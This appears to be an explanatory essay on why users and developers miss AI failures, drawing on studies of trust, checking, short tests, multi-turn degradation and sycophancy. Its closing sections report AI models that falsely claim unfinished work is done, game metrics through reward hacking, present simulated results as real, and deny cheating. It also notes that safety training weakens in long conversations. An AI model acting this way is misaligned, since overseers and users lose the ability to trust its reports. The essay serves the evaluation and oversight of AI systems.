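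| Invisible failure | 14 | 21 |

A conversation with a highly skilled user is about 13 times as likely to contain a visible failure. The least skilled users have fewer failures overall but more conversations in which something went wrong and they gave no sign of it.

Anyone who learns about failures from complaints will therefore hear from skilled users far more than their numbers warrant. Whether skilled users make most of the complaints depends on how common they are, and in WildChat they are rare. Conversations with the least skilled users produce more visible failures in total if they are more than 13 times as common as conversations with skilled users. Even then, developers hear about only a small fraction of beginners' problems, and that fraction may well be unrepresentative.

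Harder tasks help explain why skilled users fail more often. Their tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled users. Potts and Sudhof modelled the odds of success using skill, complexity and conversation length. Going from the lowest to the highest skill raises the odds by about 40% if the other factors stay the same. But a 1.6-point rise in complexity, the difference between the two groups, cuts the odds by more than half, which outweighs the benefit of skill. Longer conversations also succeed less often, perhaps because each new answer is another chance to fail, but also because people keep writing when something has gone wrong.

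Failures in more complex tasks are less visible, so complexity can't explain why skilled users' failures are more visible. In a similar model of visibility, the same 1.6-point rise in complexity roughly halves the odds that a failure is visible, which fits the idea that errors in hard tasks are hard to spot. Conversation length helps explain the difference, since each extra turn raises the odds by about 14%. Skill also has a large effect of its own, with the odds about eight times as high at the top level as at the bottom.

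That eightfold difference is partly circular, however, because the judge inferred skill from what the user did in the conversation. It treated refining answers over several turns as a sign of skill and passive acceptance as a sign of low skill. But a failure also counts as visible only if the user responds instead of accepting the answer. A message such as "that's wrong, try again" can therefore count as evidence of both skill and a visible failure. The judge also graded conversations rather than people, so an expert who asks one quick question may appear as a beginner.

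### Why experienced users can also succeed more often

Usage data from Claude seem at first to contradict the finding that skilled users fail more. Anthropic's March 2026 *Economic Index* report used conversations from one week in February to compare people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 points after also controlling for model, type of use and country.

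Both results can be true because the two studies measured different things. Suppose a programmer gets a function that crashes, pastes in the error message and receives a version that works. Potts and Sudhof count any sign of failure during a conversation, so this one has a visible failure. Anthropic asked Claude whether each conversation succeeded, and this one probably did. Skilled users may run into more failures and still get what they need, because they correct the failures they see. The two results also agree when the task is held constant, since Potts and Sudhof found that skill raises the odds of success at a given level of complexity and conversation length.

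Time since signing up is also a different measure from skill within a conversation. Longer-standing users brought somewhat more demanding work to Claude than newer users did, but this difference may have been smaller than the one between Potts and Sudhof's highest and lowest groups. Some of the longer-standing users' advantage may not come from learning. Anthropic notes that early adopters may be more technical and that people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude. But if Claude counts beginners' unnoticed failures as successes, the true advantage of experience is larger than the measured one.

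### People who never learn the right answer

An experiment can show whether people notice errors, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. The students got about half right, no better than guessing. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

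During the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student on a question the student was unsure about. One group of students learned the correct answer after each discussion, and another did not. The table gives the share of students who adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth discussion.

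| Assistant's record in the first four discussions | Students who learned the correct answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students who received no feedback relied as much on an assistant that had been wrong all four times as on one that had been right every time. Students with and without feedback took part in separate experiments, but a third experiment that assigned feedback at random found the same pattern. At the end of the third experiment, the assistant argued for the wrong answer to a question that each student had answered correctly and with high confidence. Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong changed the minds of 48% of students, and the one that had always been right changed the minds of 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With feedback,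 the figures were 21% and 67%.

The last of these figures shows how a good record can make an error harder to catch. Two thirds of the students who had seen the assistant be right four times let it talk them out of a correct answer they had been confident about. But trust did not depend on a good record. Students relied heavily on the assistant from the start and became more sceptical only when they learned that it had been wrong. This fits the finding by Anthis and colleagues that people use a tool less after they see its errors, which gives users who never find out about the errors no reason to cut back.

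Students' own knowledge protected them somewhat from the assistant's errors. The more confident they had been in an answer, the less likely they were to change it. In the first discussion, which was always about a question they felt sure of, 84% of those the assistant disagreed with accepted its view when it was right, and 57% did when it was wrong. On the questions they were least sure about, they accepted true and false claims about equally often. People who ask a chatbot about things they don't know are mostly in the same position as these unsure students.

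Persuasive wording appears to matter too. In the third experiment, some students saw only a one-line message that stated the supposed answer without arguing for it. This changed the minds of 17%, compared with 42% for a conversation. Students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) also reported getting convincing, sophisticated answers from AI that turned out to be wrong.

These percentages don't show how often users notice errors in ordinary use, because the researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up, and the students could not look anything up. Some students also had suspicions they did not act on. Without feedback, students thought the always-wrong assistant was wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they relied on both equally. A user may sense that a system is unreliable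 without being able to say which answer is wrong.

Other experiments have found similar reliance on wrong answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer in place of one's own reasoning. They gave people problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have an obvious but wrong answer (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Participants accepted correct AI answers 93% of the time and incorrect ones 80% of the time (The Next Web, *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*). People who trusted technology more were more likely to follow faulty advice, while those who enjoy thinking hard rejected it more often (PsyPost, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*).

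Lack of effort only partly explains why users miss failures. In an experiment covered in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, researchers deliberately used a model that usually answered their questions wrong. People with access to it answered 9% of questions correctly, compared with 27% for people without AI. They said "I don't know" 3% of the time, compared with 44%. Financial rewards raised the AI group's accuracy only to 16%.

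Distrust alone is not a solution, because people also reject good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice in three quarters of trials. Participants overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. Since most advice was correct, about two thirds of overrides were mistakes. Richer interfaces led people to follow the AI more often but did not help them tell good advice from bad. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that greater trust in chatbots was associated with higher accuracy when the chatbot was right and lower accuracy when it was wrong.

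When users correct an AI that was right, the log can appear to contain a failure that never happened. Complaints can therefore overstate some failures while missing many others.

### Checking takes time

Most people say they check what AI tells them. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they did it at least sometimes and 13% said always. About a quarter said they compared the output with other sources. These are self-reports, and "sometimes" may mean once a month, so the survey does not conflict with the high rates at which people accept AI output in experiments.

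Respondents' reasons for not checking were mostly sensible. Some used AI only for fun or for unimportant tasks, and others had checked at first but stopped after finding the answers reliable. One explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Another 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this habit fails when all the errors in the output are hard to detect.

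A simple calculation shows when a check is worth the time. It saves time on average if

f × q × L > k

where f is the failure rate, q is the chance that a check finds a failure, L is the time lost if the failure goes unnoticed and k is the time the check takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check takes three minutes and finds 80% of failures, and that an unnoticed failure costs an hour. With a failure rate of 10%, a check saves 4.8 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile. If a better model brings the rate down to 2%, a check saves about one minute and is no longer worth three.

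Over 1,000 tasks, the old model fails 100 times and the user catches 80 of the failures. The new model fails 20 times, and a user who has stopped checking catches none. The user saves 50 hours of checking and is better off, but 20 failures go unnoticed with either model. The failures the user knows about fall from 80 to zero, so the improvement looks larger than it is. This calculation leaves out losses to other people, such as a client who relies on the user's report.

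Users may check output even less when it looks finished. The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 9,830 multi-turn conversations from January 2026, about 12% of which produced output such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. In those conversations, users were more likely than in the other conversations to state their goal clearly (by 14.7 percentage points), but less likely to point out missing context (5.2 points), check facts (3.7 points) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points). The polish of the output is only one possible explanation. Accuracy may matter less for a web page design than for a legal question, and people may test a program or show a draft to a colleague without Anthropic seeing it.

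Checking is even harder when an agent, like the shopkeeper's, has taken many steps that the user did not see, especially if it describes failed work as finished.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can also catch many of a system's errors and still misjudge how much it is helping them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's 2025 trial, which followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. As in the later trial, METR chose at random which tasks allowed AI. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

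| | Change in task time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

On average, AI lengthened a job that would take 100 minutes without it to 119 minutes, but the developers believed afterwards that it had shortened the job to 80. Outside experts also wrongly expected AI to save time, with economists forecasting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%.

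The developers accepted less than 44% of the code the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean up AI code. They were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged how AI affected the time a task took. They did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. Some also found that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on how much this contributed.

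The slowdown occurred among experts using early-2025 tools on large projects they knew well. Becker and colleagues warned at the time against applying the finding to other settings or future models, and METR's second trial points towards a speedup. The gap between perceived and actual speed may last longer than the slowdown, because better tools do not give people a way to compare the same task with and without AI. The gap could also reverse, with users of a much faster tool underestimating how much time it saves them.

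## What quick tests miss and longer conversations show

Even someone who spots every error learns little about an AI system from a few short prompts. A small number of tries will usually miss uncommon failures, small error rates add up over a long job, and some failures appear only after several messages.

### What twenty correct answers show

Suppose the tenant with the lease tests a chatbot on 20 questions about renting and gets 20 correct answers. If the chatbot fails at rate f, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, the chance of seeing no failures in n tries is

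(1 − f)ⁿ

Setting the chance of no failures in n tries, (1 − f)^n, equal to 5% and solving for f gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For 20 tries the bound is 13.9%, because at any higher rate a clean run of 20 would happen less than 5% of the time. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n, or 15% here. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Tries without a failure | 95% bound on the failure rate | Chance that a test of this length misses a 1% failure rate |
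|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost zero |

The 86% figure is a lower bound, so the chatbot may well be much more reliable than that, but the tenant can't tell from 20 answers.

Small tests are also poor at comparing systems. If one chatbot fails 5% of the time and another 10%, and each gets 20 questions, the worse chatbot will do at least as well as the better one in about 39% of such tests.

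These figures apply if the questions are a random sample of what the tenant will later ask. Twenty questions about notice periods reveal little about the AI's answers on deposits, and twenty rewordings of one question are closer to one test than to twenty.

### Small error rates over a long job

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time looks nearly perfect in a short trial, since it completes five steps without an error 95% of the time. Over 100 independent steps, the chance of no error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

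That calculation assumes that nobody fixes any errors. If the agent repairs half of its mistakes, 61% of 100-step jobs end with no unrepaired errors, and if it repairs nine in ten, 90% do. The ability to recover can therefore matter as much as the error rate, but a short trial in which nothing goes wrong gives no evidence about that ability.

The calculation also assumes that errors are spread evenly across jobs. An agent could average the same 99% by doing 99 jobs perfectly and getting every step of one job wrong, and then 99% of its jobs would succeed. Less extremely, if the agent makes no errors on half of its jobs and errs on 2% of steps in the rest, 57% of jobs have no errors. Errors can also cause other errors, as when an agent misreads a date and bases later calculations on it. If each step still succeeds 99% of the time when all earlier steps were correct, the share of error-free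 jobs stays at 37%, but the remaining jobs contain more mistakes.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how errors build up as models repeatedly edit documents from 52 professional fields. They gave each model a real document and a reversible editing task. For example, the model split an accounting ledger into files by expense type and then merged them back in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference is damage. Each model did ten such round trips, or 20 edits, starting each edit in a new session with the document produced by the previous one.

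The table shows how closely the document matched the original, with 100 being a perfect match. The last column shows what the score would have been if every round trip had done the same proportional damage as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | Projection from the first 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39 |
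| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41 |

The damage slowed in every case, perhaps because some later errors hit text that was already wrong. Simple multiplication therefore overestimates the damage. But the short test still predicts longer-run results poorly, since GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two edits and 16 points apart after twenty.

Python code was the only kind of document that most models kept almost perfectly intact. Nobody checked the documents between edits, so a careful user would have ended up with less damage. However, Laban, Schnabel and Neville found that the damage came from sparse but severe errors, which are easy to overlook in a long file.

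### The same task, all at once or in pieces

In those editing tests, the model started fresh each time. In a conversation, it also has to deal with everything it and the user have already written.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how much this matters by giving models the same tasks either all at once or split across several messages. In one school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact per message. If the melting comes last, a model may already have answered "three hours" and must then withdraw that answer.

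The researchers split 600 tasks in this way. The tasks covered code, database queries, commands to other software, maths, captions for tables, and summaries of documents. A cheap language model played the user and revealed at most one fact per message. Fifteen models attempted each task ten times in each format, producing more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

Every model did worse on every kind of task when the information came in pieces, with an average loss of 39%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 97% to 73% on code and from 93% to 46% on database queries. Rewording can't explain most of the loss, because models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in a single message.

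When a task was split, the models could often still solve it, but their results varied much more between attempts. Laban and colleagues ran each task repeatedly and compared each model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad runs (the 10th percentile). Splitting the task lowered scores on the good runs by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Someone who tries a conversation only once will therefore overrate the system after a good run or underrate it after a bad one.

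Scores fell partly because models gave full answers before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on their own wrong answers. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and lost details from the middle. Repeating all the facts in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77%, still well below the 93% it scored when given everything at the start. The researchers therefore advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one with all their requirements in the first message.

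In the 2026 conference version of the paper, the researchers call the experiment a stress test, not a measurement of ordinary conversations. They think it probably understates the problem, since real users also change their minds, misunderstand terms or never supply a missing fact. But it may also overstate the problem, because the simulated user never points out a mistake. The scoring favoured the split version, because there a model could make several attempts and keep its best score.

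### How newer models do

Laban later repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026), and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Another test suggests that current models have largely overcome part of the original problem, at least on some tasks. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) separated three things a user might do: reveal details gradually, change earlier details, or move on from one task to a related one. Each happened twice in a conversation. The table gives GPT 5.5's accuracy.

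| What the user does | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the whole task at once | 99% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Reveals details gradually | 96% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Changes details | 97% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Switches tasks | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| Does all three | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Revealing details gradually now lowers maths scores only slightly, but switching tasks lowers them much more. The samples in these tests are also small. The software column covers only 50 tasks, so the fall from 86% to 80% is a difference of three tasks. Some older models scored zero on software repair in the longer conversations, largely because they used up the 100 tool calls allowed per message, so those zeros partly reflect the test's rules.

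In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found far larger losses using 414 of the original split tasks. Across eight mostly small or inexpensive models, average accuracy fell from 92% to 55%. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell only from 96% to 93% on code, but from 94% to 43% on database queries.

Seven of the eight models scored between 36% and 43% on the split database queries, although they ranged from a small open model to recent commercial ones. Such similar scores suggest that something about the test limited them all. Chen and colleagues scored only the final reply, whereas the original experiment credited the best attempt, so a model could lose a point by giving the right query one message too early. The models do seem to have had the necessary information, because additional training raised one small model's score on the queries from 42% to 64%.

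Their most useful finding is that a model may still use a proposal after the user rejects it. In one conversation, one worker earns $0.80 per task, another earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user suggests raising the $0.80 to $0.90, then rejects the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna calculated with $0.90 anyway and gave the difference as $8 instead of $6. On average, a rejected proposal lowered accuracy by a further 8 points, and 60% of the resulting new errors included the rejected content. A quick test can't reveal this weakness unless the tester thinks to propose a change and then reject it.

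Other results vary with the task and the model. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) used 1.5 million simulated conversations to test ten models that could look up documents. When the question came in pieces, answer quality fell by 11.7% and results varied 47% more between runs. For some systems, much of the loss appeared even when all the pieces came in a single message, because rewording the question as conversational clues made it a worse search query. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of how assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation, GPT-5's performance stayed almost stable as conversations got longer, while smaller open models got worse.

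Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models can do the task but misread what the user wants. Training results in *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) support this. Small models trained on their own answers to the complete version of each task reached between 92% and 100% of their single-message performance. Developers can therefore fix at least part of the weakness, which may be why it has shrunk most in coding, where long conversations are common.

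Further messages can improve an agent's results as well as worsen them, and they can change which system looks best. On 42 single-message coding tasks in *UserSWE* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 solved 79% and GPT-6-Astra solved 62%. In the benchmark's longer conversations with simulated users, GPT-6-Astra was last of the four leading agents through the third message but had solved the most tasks by the eighth. A team planning long conversations with an agent could therefore choose the wrong one if it relied on a single-message test.

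### Safeguards in long conversations

Long conversations can also weaken a system's safety training. In August 2025, after cases in which people had used ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and could degrade as a conversation grew. In its example, ChatGPT correctly gives a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. A tester who sends one worrying message and gets the hotline number would conclude that the safeguard works.

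Random sampling would rarely find such conversations either. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, according to heise's *ChatGPT* (2025). By the rule of three, a tester would need about 30,000 random messages to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Developers have to build such conversations deliberately, which they can do only for problems they have already thought of.

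OpenAI has since reported, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that an update developed with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. According to heise, the share of satisfactory responses rose from 27% to 92% in conversations that suggested psychosis or mania. The Decoder reported a rise from 77% to 91% in conversations about suicide. OpenAI also reported that the updated model was over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations.

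The 27% figure is for GPT-5, which OpenAI had said two months earlier cut poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. A model can improve a great deal on its predecessor and still fail most of the time. The same caution applies to a 2026 update that used short summaries to carry safety information forward from earlier messages. OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others.

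All these figures come from OpenAI's own tests, which use its own definition of a good response. They are good evidence that the company reduced the failures it was looking for, but weaker evidence about what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot every night for months. The company is developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

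A system can pass both small and large tests and still have an obvious fault. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. As well as flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested a model update before releasing it. The company ran the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The users who had the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model felt that it was "slightly off". None of the tests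 that decided the release measured sycophancy.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had changed the model's standing instructions in response to what it saw in real use, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like agreement. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, and believes this helped weaken the part of the training that had kept sycophancy in check. The training and the test therefore had the same weakness. In its first statement, quoted on its user forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

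The public knows about this warning only because the release went badly. Testers may have had similar doubts before releases that went well, and nobody would have written those up, so this case doesn't show that developers should always trust an expert's unease. OpenAI drew a more limited lesson and promised to give such impressions more weight, add tests for sycophancy and block a release over behavioural problems even when user ratings look good.

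This fault also didn't take months of use to appear. A short test designed to detect flattery might have caught it, although some models flatter more as a conversation continues. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checked models for undesirable behaviour towards users, first in replies to opening messages and then in later turns of real conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked 5th and 6th on the opening messages but 11th and 14th in the longer conversations, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech far more often there.

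### What voting sites measure

Public voting sites use a similar kind of rating. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known example, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, much as chess rating systems do with game results. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

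Such sites hide the names, which prevents a company's reputation from swaying the vote. Visitors bring prompts that no test designer would have invented, and a large number of votes can reveal small differences in preference.

But preference votes don't measure how often a model fails. If two models tell the tenant that the notice period is thirty days when it is sixty, the tenant will still vote for one of them, probably the one that explains its wrong answer more clearly. Both models could gain votes against older models by improving their style, without getting any more leases right. Voters also often can't tell which answer is correct, and the experiments by Jones and colleagues showed how readily people accept a persuasive wrong one.

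A typical vote follows one short prompt, so it reveals little about whether a model remembers an instruction 30 messages later, keeps a document intact through 20 edits, or becomes more flattering over a month. Visitors seldom depend on the answer, so they have little reason to check it before voting. They also cannot change their vote if they discover a problem with the answer the next day.

### What quick tests do well

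Quick tests are good at finding common failures. If a system fails on one request in five, 20 random tries will show at least one failure about 99% of the time. The tests are also quick enough for a user to repeat whenever the system changes. A tenants' advice service could keep 20 questions with known answers and ask them again after each update. If the chatbot suddenly gets six wrong, the service will know within minutes that the update may have caused a problem.

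Short tests can also resemble real use quite closely. Most of the ChatGPT conversations that Potts and Sudhof sampled, for example, had only one user message. Results from short tests often carry over to longer ones. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the ranking of 15 models on opening messages correlated at 0.73 with their ranking in longer conversations, despite the exceptions among the Claude models.

A quick test can also make a system look worse than it is, especially if the test is a single trick question. One failure in one try is compatible with a failure rate as low as 5% on similar questions, and it is even weaker evidence about other tasks. People also tend to choose a trick question because it has already fooled a system, and they seldom mention the puzzles the system solved.

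## What extended work on hard-to-check tasks reveals

Quick tests work best when the tester already knows the answers, but much of the work people want done has no answer key. A task is hard to check if people can't quickly verify the result with a test, a program or a brief expert review, as with planning an experiment or restructuring a large piece of software. AI systems tend to fail more often at these tasks, and users notice a smaller share of the failures. Someone who uses a system for this kind of work for weeks can therefore form a much lower opinion of it than most users do.

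### How difficulty hides failures

Harder tasks usually have more steps, more conditions to satisfy and fewer close precedents in a model's training data, so there are more ways to fail. They also tend to be harder to check. Anyone can look up a capital city, but judging a 40-page market analysis requires retracing its sources and assumptions. The two kinds of difficulty don't always go together. A formal mathematical proof may be extremely hard to find even though a program can check it, while a forecast of next year's rents takes a minute to write but can't be checked until those rents are known.

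This table uses invented numbers for a system that attempts 100 tasks at each of three levels of difficulty.

| Per 100 tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2 | 15 | 40 |
| Share of failures noticed | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| Noticed failures | 1.8 | 9 | 4 |
| Unnoticed failures | 0.2 | 6 | 36 |
| Failures among results that look successful | 0.2% | 7% | 38% |

If users complain about the same share of the failures they notice at every difficulty level, medium tasks draw the most complaints, even though 70% of failures are on hard tasks. Someone judging by complaints would think hard tasks were less than half as error-prone as medium ones.

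The number of noticed failures per task is the failure rate, f, times the noticing rate, d. Users notice more failures on medium tasks than on easy ones, because f is 7.5 times as high while d is only a third lower. They notice fewer on hard tasks than on medium ones, because f is less than three times as high while d is a sixth as high.

Long use can raise the share of failures a user notices, because later work depends on earlier results. A wrong total in a spreadsheet may go unnoticed until somebody uses it to pay a bill. Suppose a specialist brings the system only hard tasks, builds on the results for weeks and eventually notices half of the failures, or 20 per 100 tasks. An ordinary user whose tasks are 80% easy, 15% medium and 5% hard notices about three per 100, so the specialist notices nearly seven times as many failures per task in the same system.

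### Greenblatt's account

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes this kind of specialist use in detail. The post mainly concerns two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. He uses "misaligned" to mean that the models often don't genuinely try to do what they are supposed to do. He does not think they were deliberately sabotaging his work or pursuing a consistent hidden goal.

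Many of Greenblatt's tasks were very difficult or hard to check, and often they were not typical programming. He frequently let agents run for long periods without human input. In his most automated setup, a planning agent split a project into tasks and started other agents to do them. He acknowledges that working this way probably makes the problems more common, more visible or both. He expects people who work closely with an AI on typical programming to see fewer of them.

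One common problem was stopping early. On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then reported that it had finished. Its reports often listed the completed work at length, sometimes with tick marks, and left out or played down the rest. It was most likely to skip the trickier parts, especially where nobody could see at a glance whether they were complete. When he asked it to reproduce a published experiment on language models and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so.

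Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often. Greenblatt attributes this mostly to its context window (the amount of text a model can work with at once), which was five times as large. The problem tended to appear after a model had done a lot of work, so a larger window postponed it. A short trial probably wouldn't have revealed it in either model.

He tried to prevent early stopping by making the model complete a checklist before finishing. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited time limits that did not exist. At other times it wrote the sentence confirming it had completed the checklist when it had not. His final setup mostly fixed the problem, but it slowed the work and added bloat.

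The models also left problems out of their reports. In one case, an AI ran a script to set up new computers, and the script printed errors showing that it had failed. But the AI reported that the job was done. Greenblatt discovered the failure only when he started using the machines.

He also saw a lot of reward hacking, or cheating, where a model satisfies the measure of success on a task without doing the task. In one case, several agents had worked separately on raising a numerical score, and he asked another model to combine their approaches and describe the differences. One approach had scored high through blatant cheating, but the model did not clearly flag this in its summary, and he wasted time having it merge and tune the approaches.

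He saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of task. Cheating was more common when a task was very hard, had no clean automatic score and offered a shortcut close to a legitimate step. For example, someone testing a computer system's security may reasonably simulate one part of an attack while developing another. The models sometimes presented a mostly simulated attack as a complete success.

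Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model when a grader judges its output to be good. On a hard-to-check task, the grader may not be able to tell finished work from work that only looks finished, so the model can earn the same reward with less effort. If he is right, training favours the failures that graders miss, and users will probably miss many of them too. This is his best guess, and he did not test it.

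### A refactoring job that passed its tests

One of Greenblatt's examples shows how a failure can go undetected despite several ordinary checks. He asked Opus 4.5 to restructure some code so that it would run asynchronously, doing other work while it waited, and so that he could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote a plan that listed the changes and called for testing them.

It then added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones by default. It added none of the interruptions and did no testing. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered had not changed. Its report described keeping the old versions as an "additive approach" for backward compatibility, which made unfinished work sound like a design choice.

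Greenblatt found in a quick spot check that things did not work. When he asked the model how the new code worked, it did not mention what was missing. When he asked whether it had carried out the refactoring, it said it had not. He then told it to remove the old functions and make everything asynchronous. It did only part of this, again without saying so, and he had to ask it several more times to check whether it had finished.

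A less suspicious user could easily have accepted the work after the first report, because the plan was sensible, there was plenty of new code and all the tests passed. Nobody would then have discovered the failure until someone tried to interrupt the program.

### Flaws that models name only when asked

Opus 4.5 typically gave a correct answer when Greenblatt asked whether it had followed all its instructions. In another case, he had AIs write a set of questions that required several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away one of the intermediate answers. When he asked to see some examples, the AI showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it identified the flaw immediately.

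How often users notice failures therefore depends partly on what they ask. Asking directly about problems takes almost no effort, but people who are satisfied with a result have little reason to do it. Asking also produces false alarms. Greenblatt once asked a model to look for issues in something that had none, and it repeatedly asked him which issue he was hinting at. In the comments on the post, the head of a security company reports a similar problem with AI reviews of customers' code. When the AI finds no real weakness, it often reports something accurate but harmless, such as a missing login on a page that was never meant to have one.

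Models don't always admit what they did, either. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks given by the UK's AI Security Institute, and most would not admit it when asked. Greenblatt worked mostly with two models from one company, so his experience may not carry over to other models or to this kind of test. Another commenter points to a case published by Anthropic, in which a version of its later model Claude Mythos Preview had never started part of a job. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model invented technical details and discouraged the user from checking.

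Using a second AI as a reviewer helped Greenblatt, but the reviewers often accepted the first AI's account of its own work. They caught more cheating when he told them exactly what kind to look for, which he could do only for kinds he already knew about. The reviewers' ratings sometimes correlated poorly with real progress, because attempts that involved cheating achieved less but looked better.

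Choosing the best-looking of several attempts can make this worse. Suppose each of four attempts has a 20% chance of cheating, and a fooled reviewer always prefers a cheat to honest work. The reviewer then picks a cheat whenever at least one attempt cheats, which happens 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). Greenblatt thinks he saw more cheating when several agents attempted the same task in this way, although he notes that those tasks were also larger.

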